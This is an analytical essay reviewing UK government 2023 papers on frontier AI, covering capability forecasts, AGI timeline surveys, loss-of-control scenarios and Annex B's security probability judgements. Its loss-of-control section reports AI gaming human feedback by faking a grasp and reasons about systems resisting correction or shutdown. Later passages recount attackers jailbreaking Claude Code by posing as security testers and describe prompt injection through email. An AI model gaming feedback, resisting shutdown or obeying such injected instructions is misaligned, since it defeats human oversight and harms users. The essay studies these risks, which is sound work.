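Some abilities also seemed to arrive all at once. A chart in the discussion paper came from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could hardly do short sums until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply.

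Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo challenged this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten words long, all ten must be right, and the model is equally likely to get each one right. The chance of a fully correct answer is then the per-word accuracy raised to the tenth power.

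| Chance of getting each word right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Per-word accuracy rises by 30 points between the first two models and by 15 between the last two, while the score rises by 11 points and then by 49. A researcher who sees only the right-hand column will conclude that the ability appeared suddenly, though the underlying skill improved steadily.

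Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under just two marking schemes, neither of which gave partial credit.

This is a strong argument about measurement, but it is less useful to a government, because someone who wants a working program or cyber-attack may get nothing from one that is 90% correct. For that person, the all-or-nothing score is the right one, and the jump is real. A smooth underlying measure would give warning only if forecasters knew which measure to track and how high it had to go before the ability became useful. Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2020, when they wrote that smooth improvements in the loss might hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability.

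The discussion paper covers the dispute very briefly. Officials wrote that the interpretation of the examples "is contested", cited one paper for each side, and added that "in any case" nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities a model would gain from more compute. This seems right to me as a description of 2023, whichever side was correct.

GO-Science gave the dispute more space in Annex A but reported two different objections, neither about marking. Some experts thought the supposedly emergent abilities came from models following instructions and matching patterns in their training data. Others pointed out that many of these abilities, such as producing text, were at least the kind of thing one would expect from a language model. GO-Science then wrote that detailed predictions would be difficult while many experts interpreted new abilities as emergent. But experts' interpretation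 doesn't make an ability harder to predict, and if Schaeffer and colleagues were right, some of these abilities were more predictable than the experts thought. GO-Science made a more useful comment that if an ability proves reliable in many uses, however it arises, it is evidence that current designs are at least part of the way to systems that can do many human tasks.

### From "likely" to "will"

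The discussion paper becomes more certain that progress will continue. The summary at the start of its chapter on future capabilities says that rapid progress "will likely continue", and a later heading in the chapter keeps "likely" and adds a period, "several years". The conclusion drops "likely" and states that "systematic trends driving recent growth will continue for the next several years", though nothing in between justifies the change.

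Part of the explanation may be that the earlier statements are about AI progress, while the conclusion is about the trends behind it in compute, data and algorithms. Officials had already used "will" for one of these trends, writing that investment would continue to grow rapidly over the next few years. Their evidence was a Goldman Sachs forecast and a projection of compute trends, so even there they were stating forecasts as fact. They had no comparable evidence that data and algorithms were certain to keep improving.

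In the next sentence of the conclusion, officials gave as their reason that more compute, more data and better algorithms are correlated with AI performance. This correlation would explain why systems improve if the inputs keep growing, but not why the inputs would keep growing. That growth depends on money, chips and text.

The change from "likely" to "will" mattered because many readers go straight to the conclusion. On the government's probability yardstick, "likely" means a 55–75% chance, which leaves a substantial chance of a slowdown. The discussion paper doesn't include the yardstick, so officials may not have meant the word so precisely, but "will" leaves no chance of a slowdown. They kept other hedges in the conclusion, writing that progress "could be fast and surprising in certain ways" and reporting the view that general AI might not come soon. The confident sentence was therefore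 probably a result of compressing the argument, and I see no reason to suspect that officials were trying to exaggerate.

### What the annexes said about the pace

GO-Science was more careful in Annex A, writing that frontier models were almost certain to improve over the next few years, but only if developers could still get the data, computing power, money and skills they needed. This claim is weaker than the one in the discussion paper because it is conditional and even slow improvement would satisfy it. GO-Science could therefore use the strongest term on the yardstick. It added that it was unclear which capabilities would come, or when.

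The UK Government's Annex B has the shortest horizon. Officials judged it unlikely that the pace of development would slow before 2025, and almost certain that developers would release larger and better language models. They thought it unclear how far this would lead to significantly better practical applications by then.

| Document | What it is about | Period | Strength | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
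| Discussion paper, main text | Rapid AI progress continuing | "several years" | likely | none |
| Discussion paper, conclusion | The trends behind progress continuing | "next several years" | will | none |
| Annex A | Models getting more capable | "next few years" | almost certain | data, compute, funding and skills |
| Annex B | The pace of development slowing | to 2025 | unlikely | none |

The four statements are compatible, apart from the "will". By using "unlikely" in Annex B, officials allowed about a one in three chance of a slowdown within roughly a year, and the chance over several years would presumably be higher. But the discussion paper's conclusion gives policymakers no reason to plan for a slowdown, while Annex A shows them which supplies to watch.

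GO-Science also reported that the experts it consulted disagreed about the role of scaling in getting from the AI of 2023 to systems that matched people across most mental tasks, assuming that nobody intervened to change how developers worked. Some expected that more compute, data and money would keep delivering the necessary breakthroughs with existing designs. Others thought that scaling was bound to reach limits, and that keeping up the pace would take significant advances in model design, algorithms and hardware. GO-Science noted that some experts were in between, but it didn't say how many were in either camp. Those numbers would have been useful, since a 45–5 split and a 25–25 split call for different plans.

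Both camps could accept GO-Science's list of four things that might make the current approach falter: compute, scaling laws, data and adoption. Officials argued in the discussion paper that a limit on any one factor was unlikely to stop AI progress as a whole, because spending, hardware, algorithms and improvements after training could each drive it separately. The list seems to conflict with that argument, but GO-Science was writing about scaling up current systems, which could falter while progress continued by another route.

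GO-Science's list omits the possibility that the loss could keep falling as predicted while the abilities people want stopped improving. This could happen because the link between the two is only a correlation. Slow adoption would be a sign of it, but businesses adopt technology slowly for many reasons. Officials came closest to this possibility in Annex B, where they questioned whether larger models would be much more useful in practice.

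### The record since 2023

Annex B's judgement about the pace was right. Training compute kept growing, and the systems got much better at tasks that the 2023 models had failed. They improved especially quickly in mathematics. In Annex A, GO-Science reported that GPT-4 had ranked in the bottom 20% on the AMC 10, a competition for American school pupils. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its new model, o1, solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, the harder exam that the best AMC entrants go on to take. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, had solved 12%.

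Scaling laws for next-word prediction don't account for o1's improvement, because OpenAI achieved it by other means. Developers had long used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, to make chatbots more helpful. For o1, OpenAI used it to teach the model to work through a problem at length before answering. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reported that the model kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Thinking time uses compute after training, so a count of training compute leaves it out.

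The discussion paper anticipated some of this. Officials wrote that asking a model to think step by step significantly improved its performance on maths and logic, and they expected better prompts, tools and fine-tuning data to bring further gains. But they described these improvements as cheap and concluded that a wide range of actors could make them. They also wrote that the vast majority of compute went on pre-training, where models learnt most of their core capabilities. They did not foresee that developers would use large amounts of compute in the later stages too. GO-Science wrote that companies were expected to release systems with better planning and memory before 2024, which was about nine months too early for a model like o1.

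Neither of GO-Science's two camps was clearly right. The developers of reasoning models kept the transformer, as the believers in scaling expected, but needed a new way of training it, as the other camp had predicted. Total training compute also became a less reliable guide to which model was better, since GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 but was more capable.

The statement that has aged worst is about agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Officials wrote in the discussion paper that agents struggled with most tasks and "often get stuck in loops and cannot self-correct, or fail at crucial steps". This was fair in October 2023. The best-known agent, AutoGPT, used software to make a language model plan, act and check its own progress. According to an unverified blog post, it had built an app, but other users found that it got stuck in loops. Researchers at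 ARC Evals, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asked agents based on GPT-4 and Claude to list the top ten BBC news articles, and the results were inconsistent. GO-Science expected that better agents would require substantial research, and listed planning, accuracy, working memory and self-correction among the things still missing.

In March 2025, Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, formerly ARC Evals, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then worked out how long a task could take a person before an AI agent's success rate fell to 50%. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. It was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, and later models have gone well past that. An agent that gets stuck in loops can't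 complete 50-minute tasks half the time, so officials' description was out of date within eighteen months.

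## When human-level AI might arrive, and whether it could be controlled

Researchers use the terms human-level AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that match people at nearly everything. Both of the UK government's longer papers of October 2023 cited surveys on when such systems might arrive. The discussion paper cited surveys in which researchers saw a better than 10% chance by 2035, while Annex A, by GO-Science, cited surveys that put the 50% date between 2040 and 2068. The papers drew partly on the same surveys but reported different probabilities, so an official who read only the discussion paper might start planning sooner than one who read only Annex A.

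The papers also defined AGI differently. The discussion paper described it as highly autonomous agents that do most economically valuable tasks better than human experts. GO-Science's glossary defined it as human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks, which leaves out physical work. GO-Science added that experts defined AGI in different ways, so people would probably argue about whether a system qualified even after someone had built it.

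GO-Science also asked its own experts for dates, and their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at the leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, while other experts thought it was impossible. According to a footnote, the sample was not statistically representative but did illustrate how uncertain experts were. That is reasonable, but a range from the earliest answer to the latest is a poor summary, because one person can set either end and the range tends to widen as more people answer.

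### The surveys behind the 10%

Officials wrote that in "some surveys" the median respondent gave a greater than 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Note 100 lists three surveys, all of researchers who had published on machine learning.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of the 1,634 researchers who published at two leading conferences in 2015, of whom 352 replied in 2016. They estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some gave the chance of this within set numbers of years, and others gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

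They asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is logically a very similar question. The date by which respondents gave this a 50% chance was, on average, 122 years away.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey, run in 2019 with authors from the 2018 conferences. It set a lower bar, requiring machines to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The researchers also recontacted respondents from 2016 and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. These 49 had moved their 50% date back by 14 years, though the group is so small that the change could be due to chance. AI Impacts, a research project, ran the third survey in 2022, with 734 respondents.

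| Survey and question | Forecasts used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, every task | up to 352 | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, every occupation | a subset | 10% by 2036, 50% by 2138 |
| Zhang and colleagues, over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 289 | 50% by 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, every task, people asked twice | 49 | 50% by 2076 (2062 when first asked) |

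The phrase "median respondent" doesn't fit the first survey, because its headline forecast is a mean. If two researchers in ten gave a 50% chance by 2035 and the other eight gave none, the mean would be 10% and the median zero. Grace and colleagues also published median answers to the question about occupations, which put the date for a 10% chance 50 years away, in 2066.

On the question about tasks, the discussion paper's 10% figure looks too low. A straight line between the survey's 10% and 50% points gives a chance of about 21% by 2035. The same survey therefore supports either about twice the paper's figure or a chance below 10%, depending on the question and the type of average. The paper's phrases "some surveys" and "greater than 10%" are vague enough to remain defensible, but they hide how much the survey's results vary.

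### What a 10% figure leaves out

There is a good case for quoting the early end of a forecast. Governments build flood defences against floods that probably won't come in any given year, and a 10% chance of a change as large as human-level AI within twelve years would justify some preparation. Quoting only the date by which the chance reaches 50%, around 2060, would encourage delay.

A reader who sees only the 10% date can't tell whether the experts' middle estimate was 2040 or 2100. GO-Science gave only the 50% date, which doesn't show how likely an early arrival is. Either paper could have avoided this by giving both dates from one survey in a single sentence.

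The omission also made the next part of the discussion paper misleading. Officials wrote that "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years. The word "other" wrongly suggests that these must be different people from those who saw a more than 10% chance by 2035. Somebody who sees a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2035 and a 35% chance by 2043 holds both views. The average forecasts in both surveys are similar to this, so officials' best evidence for the sceptical sentence was in the note to the sentence about 2035.

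The note they did attach to it is weaker. It cites two works. The first, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots. Respondents split almost exactly in half on questions about the importance of AGI, which falls short of "most" and doesn't address when AGI might arrive. The second is a magazine essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims that AGI is near. GO-Science cited the same essay as its evidence that researchers disagreed widely.

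Officials also wrote that these other researchers "do not agree that it is a concern". The first survey in note 100, from 2016, asked respondents about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 30% thought the problem was unimportant or not real. However, 63% thought work on it was less valuable at the time than work on other problems in the field. Most respondents thus took the concern seriously but didn't treat it as urgent, which the officials' wording doesn't convey.

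Michael and colleagues also asked researchers to guess what their peers believed. The guesses were often wrong, and researchers greatly overestimated how many thought scaling could solve real-world problems. Experts' impressions of what most researchers think are therefore not a good substitute for surveying them.

For forecasts based on trends in computing costs and research effort, officials cited only a 2021 essay by Holden Karnofsky on the state of the arguments. They wrote that such forecasts "sometimes" gave a more than 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, but did not say what the others gave. They ended the passage by noting that people had often predicted AI breakthroughs that never came.

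That history is a reason to distrust forecasts in general, including forecasts of slow progress. Elsewhere in the discussion paper, officials reported that AI had greatly surpassed expert predictions in many areas and fallen short in others. Zhang and colleagues give an example of each. Respondents in 2016 thought AI had an even chance of beating professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033, but in March 2020 DeepMind announced a system that did so. Even respondents in 2019, answering months before the announcement, said 2024. But the 2016 forecasts also implied that about four of the survey's milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were, although that gap could be due to chance.

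### Interested experts and imperfect surveys

GO-Science was blunter than the discussion paper about who was making the predictions, writing that many of the experts who claimed AGI was imminent had a commercial interest. Companies need investors, who respond to the impression that a model is powerful, and users, whose data help improve the next model. Independent experts generally couldn't examine the systems.

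The discussion paper gives the companies' view first, saying that several leading developers believed they might build human-level AI "this decade". It cites an OpenAI announcement and a newspaper interview with the head of Google DeepMind as evidence, but does not warn about the companies' commercial interest.

The warning doesn't show that the companies were wrong. Developers have the strongest motive to exaggerate, but they may also know more than outsiders about their next systems. The academic surveys partly avoid this problem. In the 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia.

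GO-Science warned that the surveys had weaknesses, including differing questions, small samples, poor design and selection bias. Its range of 2040 to 2068 also mixes several definitions. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues tightened this definition for their survey, and noted that the easier definitions in previous surveys should produce earlier dates. The lower end of GO-Science's range may therefore partly reflect an easier target. GO-Science also noted that some public surveys and prediction platforms gave much earlier dates for AGI. The platform it cited was Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, and the question there was about the first "weakly general" AI system, which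 sounds like an even easier target.

The form of the question also affected forecasts. In both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities gave earlier dates than those who named probabilities for fixed years. Zhang and colleagues described the timelines as 57% shorter, but their coefficient, −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to 43%. They cautioned that the result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for testing many factors. Geography made a larger difference in 2016. Respondents with first degrees from Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, while those with first degrees from North America put it 74 years away.

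The response figures officials gave for the three surveys are not comparable. They gave 406 respondents for the first survey, but that number comes from a demographic comparison, and only 352 people had answered the survey. For the second, they gave 296 respondents and a response rate of 20%. The 20% refers to 524 replies, many of them without usable forecasts, while 296 people are only 11% of those contacted. Officials reported that critics had faulted the third survey for its 17% response rate, but didn't mention that low response was a worse problem in the second.

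A low response rate matters most if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Respondents in 2016 had fewer citations and less time in the field than non-respondents. This probably had little effect on the results, because neither factor predicted the dates people forecast. Nobody could check whether people with strong opinions about AGI were more likely to reply, though Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by not mentioning the subject in the invitation.

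The surveys also couldn't represent the view that human-level AI may never arrive, because the researchers fitted curves that always reach 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. GO-Science's informal range had its faults, but it allowed for that possibility.

After reporting these dates, GO-Science argued that a focus on AGI might not be productive. A system that is far better than people at some tasks but worse at others would fall short of AGI and could still be dangerous. If that is right, a forecast that gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by sometime in the 2060s offers little reassurance about loss of control.

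### How people might lose control

Officials described two ways in which humans could lose control of AI. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or better, until taking them back becomes too difficult. This could happen even if no AI system had goals of its own. Officials compared it to climate change, which people can see happening but find hard to stop. They also cited a survey in which 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct.

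In the second, AI systems actively reduce human control. To do so, they would need both a disposition to reduce it and enough ability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions, or from training that produced goals the developers didn't intend. The argument is that many different goals are easier to achieve with more influence and less interference, so a system that consistently pursued almost any of them might resist control without anyone telling it to.

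Developers had already seen AI systems pursue unintended goals on a small scale. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train an AI to grasp a ball, and it learnt to put its claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. This supports the first step of the argument, but it falls far short of a system hiding from its operators, and officials wrote that existing systems were not capable enough to pose significant risks. No system could yet survive and copy itself across the internet unaided, although agents could do some of the relevant tasks.

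GO-Science concentrated on outcomes, and listed three paths to catastrophe:

- a capable, self-improving system pursues its goal in a harmful way and people cannot correct it or switch it off
- one company's model comes to run many critical systems, which then fail
- people come to depend on systems they don't understand.

According to GO-Science, experts disagreed about whether developers could build reliable shutdown mechanisms, which depends partly on whether models would develop a goal of avoiding shutdown. They also disagreed about whether dangerous abilities would appear only if somebody designed them or could emerge unplanned. If they could emerge unplanned, a ban on building them would be of limited use.

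### The same dispute in two papers

Both papers report the disagreement several times, in slightly different words.

| Place | Concern | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Annex A, summary | "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat | "many experts see this as highly unlikely" |
| Annex A, main text | the same, about "highly capable" systems | many experts see a "very low likelihood" and few plausible routes |
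| Discussion paper, chapter summary | "some experts are concerned" | "this is contested" |
| Discussion paper, main text | "many experts are concerned" that control could be lost for good | "many experts" think the likelihood very low |
| Discussion paper, end of chapter | systems would need control over, for example, military or financial systems | "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" |

The order in which the two views appear affects the reader's impression. GO-Science began with the danger and ended with the doubters, while the main text of the discussion paper began with the doubters and ended with the experts who feared a permanent and catastrophic loss of control. That chapter's summary refers to "some" worried experts and the main text to "many". The summary mentions the doubters only indirectly, presumably as the people who contest the point.

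The reassuring half of GO-Science's summary says many experts consider an existential risk "highly unlikely", which means a 10–20% chance on GO-Science's own probability yardstick. GO-Science defines an existential risk as human extinction or the collapse of society, and it surely didn't mean that the chance was that high. The main text has "very low likelihood", which isn't a yardstick term. The yardstick's phrase for anything up to 5% is "remote chance".

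The surveys that officials had already cited for dates also included estimates of the risk. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. In 2019 the median was 2%. These estimates are good evidence of what AI researchers thought, which is what the sentences in both papers were about, but weak evidence of the actual risk, because they assume that human-level AI arrives and the respondents had no special expertise in catastrophes.

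### What "cannot rule out" tells a reader

GO-Science's statement that the evidence was insufficient to rule out an existential threat is almost certainly true, but it fits any probability above zero, whether one in a million or nine in ten. It would also have been true in 1973, because no test of an existing machine can settle what a hypothetical later one could do. Since the statement stays true whatever researchers discover about today's systems, a government can't use it to judge whether the danger is growing.

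GO-Science's sentence does contradict anyone who is certain that the threat is impossible, and that was worth writing in a paper for ministers. The overall risk depends on whether somebody builds a capable enough system, whether it escapes control, and whether catastrophe follows. If the chances were 50%, 10% and 10%, the overall risk would be 0.5%. The sentence covers only the last of these steps, because it concerns systems that are already misaligned or badly controlled. The experts who called the threat "highly unlikely" may have been doubting any of the three, and a policymaker would want to know which, because each calls for a different response.

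Listing both sides has a similar weakness, because the papers again give no numbers for either. The two groups can also overlap, as with the dates. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% could call it both very low and a real possibility.

The notes don't help a reader weigh the two sides. For the worried side, the discussion paper cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom officials described as the two most cited computer scientists of all time, and a public statement on extinction signed by the heads of three leading AI companies and over 100 AI professors. Its evidence that "many experts" thought the likelihood very low is one magazine article by Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist. The article's title is about the need to focus on the real harm AI already causes, which is a different point. GO-Science cited the same article, but its note numbers are off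 by one here, so the printed number leads to a paper called *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

A hundred signatures also mean little unless we know how many professors could have signed. GO-Science was better placed to give a count, since it had asked at least some of its own experts when AGI might arrive. It could have reported how many of them thought an existential threat plausible, with the same footnote about its unrepresentative sample.

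In the discussion paper's conclusion, officials wrote that the risks needed more research "regardless of likelihood", so they did not have to estimate how likely the risks were. This reasoning works for research, because its cost is small compared with the possible harm. Justifying a more costly measure, such as limits on what companies may build, would require at least a rough probability.

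## The security assessment to 2025 and its probability words

In Annex B, officials used the terms of the probability yardstick to give rough probabilities for much of what they expected. Most of their judgements cover only the period to 2025, so readers can now compare several with what happened.

### Seven bands with gaps between them

Intelligence analysts learnt early that readers misunderstand vague words. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office had told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds that meant, and was surprised when Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

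The probability yardstick is a common scale for expressing likelihood. According to Defence Intelligence (2023), its analysts developed the scale in the early 2000s, and the whole UK intelligence assessment community now uses an updated version. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post dating from 2005, maintains standards for analysts across government, who number over 1,700 according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

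The table reproduces the yardstick from Annex B and shows how many judgements officials placed in each band, with repeated judgements counted once.

| Term | Range | Judgements in Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 0 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 1 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 2 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 1 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 4 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 4 |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 7 |

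The probability bands cover only 70 of the 100 percentage points. Defence Intelligence says the gaps are there to avoid a false impression of accuracy. An analyst who thinks the chance is about 22% has to choose between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely", so the reader can't treat the boundary between them as a precise threshold.

A reader can also use the bands to work out how likely the opposite outcome is. If an event is "unlikely", the chance that it won't happen is 65–75%, which falls within "likely". The word is therefore weaker here than in ordinary speech, where "unlikely" can be a polite way of saying no. "Realistic possibility" means nearly even odds, but someone who hasn't seen the scale might think it means 10% or 20%. Officials used it for the chance that generative AI would speed up technologies such as quantum computing and new materials by 2025.

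### How analysts choose a word

In its guidance, PHIA asks analysts to express likelihood with the yardstick and to explain any other probability wording they use. It also asks them to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. In practice, an analyst has to state a claim clearly enough for it to be true or false, weigh the evidence for and against it, and use the term for the band that fits.

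The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says that assessments express probability in words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. It also warns against wording that implies a judgement without making one, such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen".

Officials didn't always meet that standard in Annex B, which they wrote before this guidance came out. They wrote that synthetic media (realistic fake images, audio or video) "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, and that generative AI "could" accelerate the fall in barriers to making weapons. Neither statement matches a probability on the yardstick, and both would still be true if nothing happened. Some other statements have no hedge, such as the one that generative AI "will increase sharply" the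 speed and scale of some threats.

### Likelihood and confidence

A probability word doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can be very sure that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers might also give each a 50% chance, but would change their mind after seeing one of them train.

UK analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from its probability. According to the UK government, they base the rating on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. A short statement then explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. A low rating means the judgement could easily change.

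Officials gave no confidence ratings in Annex B. They did write that rapid progress and the lack of agreement on how to measure AI models made the risks hard to assess, and that they had chosen a short time horizon for this reason. AI in 2023 would surely have scored badly on the third criterion. But the general warning didn't show which judgements were weakest. The judgements about open-source models improving and about automated hacking probably rested on evidence of very different quality, and a minister could not have known that from the text.

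### What officials predicted

The end date of the judgements is less clear than the title suggests. Officials wrote "by 2025" and "to 2025", but one paragraph refers to "the next 18 months", which would end around April 2025. "By 2025" could also mean the start of the year. The table uses the end of 2025, which allows the most time for events to contradict the judgements.

| Judgement | Term and range | Could it be proved wrong? | Position at the end of 2025 |
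|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of development will slow | unlikely, 25–35% | yes, given an agreed measure | it had not slowed |
| Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones | highly unlikely, 10–20% | yes | they were still behind |
| Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking | unlikely, 25–35% | depends on what "fully automate" means | not for serious attacks |
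| Generative AI will amplify existing risks rather than create new ones | "more likely", no range | hardly | broadly right |
| Unanticipated threats will emerge | almost certain, 95–100% | not in practice | right, but hard to get wrong |

The first judgement held, since training compute and test scores both kept rising. The other four need more explanation.

### Open and closed models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open model, while the developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers and controls access. This matters for security because users can remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model after release. The UK Government noted that open models had mostly lagged behind the frontier, and judged in Annex B that they were highly unlikely to overtake it by 2025.

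Open models came close to the best closed models in 2025 but didn't overtake them. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that approached OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average since 2023. At the end of the year, the strongest models overall were still closed ones from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

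The judgement was therefore right, but it didn't include the size of the gap between open and closed models, which a security official most needed to know. It would have been equally right if open models had been three years behind. If the gap is a few months, any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will probably soon be available in a model without effective safeguards.

GO-Science's discussion of the same subject in Annex A was more useful, although it gave no probability. Most of the experts it consulted thought that open-source models would not catch up, because academics and open-source developers couldn't afford enough compute. But GO-Science added that Meta had the resources to compete and was still releasing open models, and that a method needing much less compute could change that. The second qualification turned out to be more important. DeepSeek put the cost of the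 final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, at under $6 million, though that figure leaves out its earlier research and the price of its chips.

GO-Science also thought a few more companies were "likely" to enter the frontier market within 18 months, possibly including Amazon and Apple. Amazon released its Nova models in December 2024, within that period. But the open developers who narrowed the gap most were Chinese, and GO-Science's list included no Chinese companies.

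### Automated hacking

Whether officials were right about hacking depends on what they meant by "fully automate computer hacking". If they meant that an AI system would break into a computer without help from a person, they were arguably wrong within months. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu and colleagues (2024) tried GPT-4 agents on test websites with 15 known types of weakness. The agents exploited 11 of the 15 within five attempts each, without being told which weakness to look for. GPT-4 was already on sale when officials wrote Annex B.

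If the judgement meant that AI would replace human hackers altogether, it was too cautious, because hardly anyone would have given that a 25–35% chance by 2025. The most sensible reading is between the two, that the judgement was about whether AI could run a serious attack on a well-defended organisation from start to finish.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported the nearest publicly known case, in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded against a small number of them. The attackers tricked the model by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be security testers. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign. The model's output also sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords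 that did not work, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

These figures come from the company whose product the attackers used, and outside security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for them to check the figures. Even if the figures are exact, people still made the main decisions, so the judgement held, though by a much smaller margin than a reader in 2023 might have expected. The judgement runs only to 2025, so it does not cover attacks by AI agents in 2026.

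In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely before 2027. The probability word is the same as in Annex B, but the deadline is about two years later, and the added words "end-to-end" and "advanced" remove most of the ambiguity.

Officials separately judged that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using generative AI to create novel malware (harmful software) than in using it for fraud, impersonation and similar crimes. The yardstick gives no range for comparisons, so this judgement could have been right whether the chance of success with novel malware was 5% or 50%.

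### Old threats and unforeseen ones

Many of the best-known cases fit the judgement that AI would mostly amplify existing risks. In early 2024, for example, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about £20 million after a video call in which the other participants, including a senior manager, were fake. Criminals impersonated managers long before generative AI, but the technology made the impersonation far more convincing.

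It is hard to think of evidence that would have refuted this judgement, because whether a threat counts as new depends on how broadly one describes it. An attacker who hides instructions in an email so that somebody's AI assistant leaks their files is committing theft, an old crime, through a new technique called prompt injection. Officials themselves listed prompt injection among the vulnerabilities that organisations would introduce by building generative AI into their systems. People who agreed on every fact about 2024 and 2025 could still disagree about whether most of the harm was new.

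The judgement about unanticipated threats is even harder to get wrong. Officials didn't say what would count as unanticipated, or by whom, and in a fast-moving field something the drafting team didn't think of will nearly always turn up. One candidate is the psychological harm chatbots can do by agreeing with troubled users, which became a public concern in 2025 and isn't among the risks listed in Annex B. The judgement doesn't deserve much credit as a forecast, but it had some use as advice, because it implied that departments should keep some capacity in reserve rather than plan only for the listed risks.

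### What a single outcome can show

A single event can't refute a probability between 0 and 100%. If officials put the chance of automated hacking at 30%, their estimate fits with it not happening, which they thought more likely, and also with it happening, since events with a 30% chance often occur.

Outcomes still provide some evidence about forecasts, and surprises provide more than confirmations. Officials gave hacking a 30% chance of becoming fully automated, while a sceptic might have given it 5%. It did not become fully automated, which favours the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.4 (95% against 70%). If it had, the outcome would have favoured officials by a factor of six (30% against 5%).

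Taking several judgements together helps a little. Officials called three events "unlikely" or "highly unlikely", with band midpoints of 30%, 30% and 15%, and none of them happened. If the events were independent, the probability of that was:

0.70 × 0.70 × 0.85 ≈ 42%

Using the edges of the bands instead gives between 34% and 51%, so even if the officials' probabilities were right, there was at best about an even chance that none of the three would happen. The fact that none did might mean the officials were slightly too cautious, or it might be luck, and three judgements are too few to tell.

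Testing whether analysts use "unlikely" properly takes a large set of judgements. If they used it 100 times, between 25 and 35 of the events should happen. If only five did, the analysts would be underestimating how much they knew. If each of the seven "almost certain" judgements had a 95% chance of being right, there would be only a 70% chance that all seven were right, so one failure would be weak evidence that the term was misused. Some of the seven can't be scored this way at all, because nobody could mark them right or wrong.

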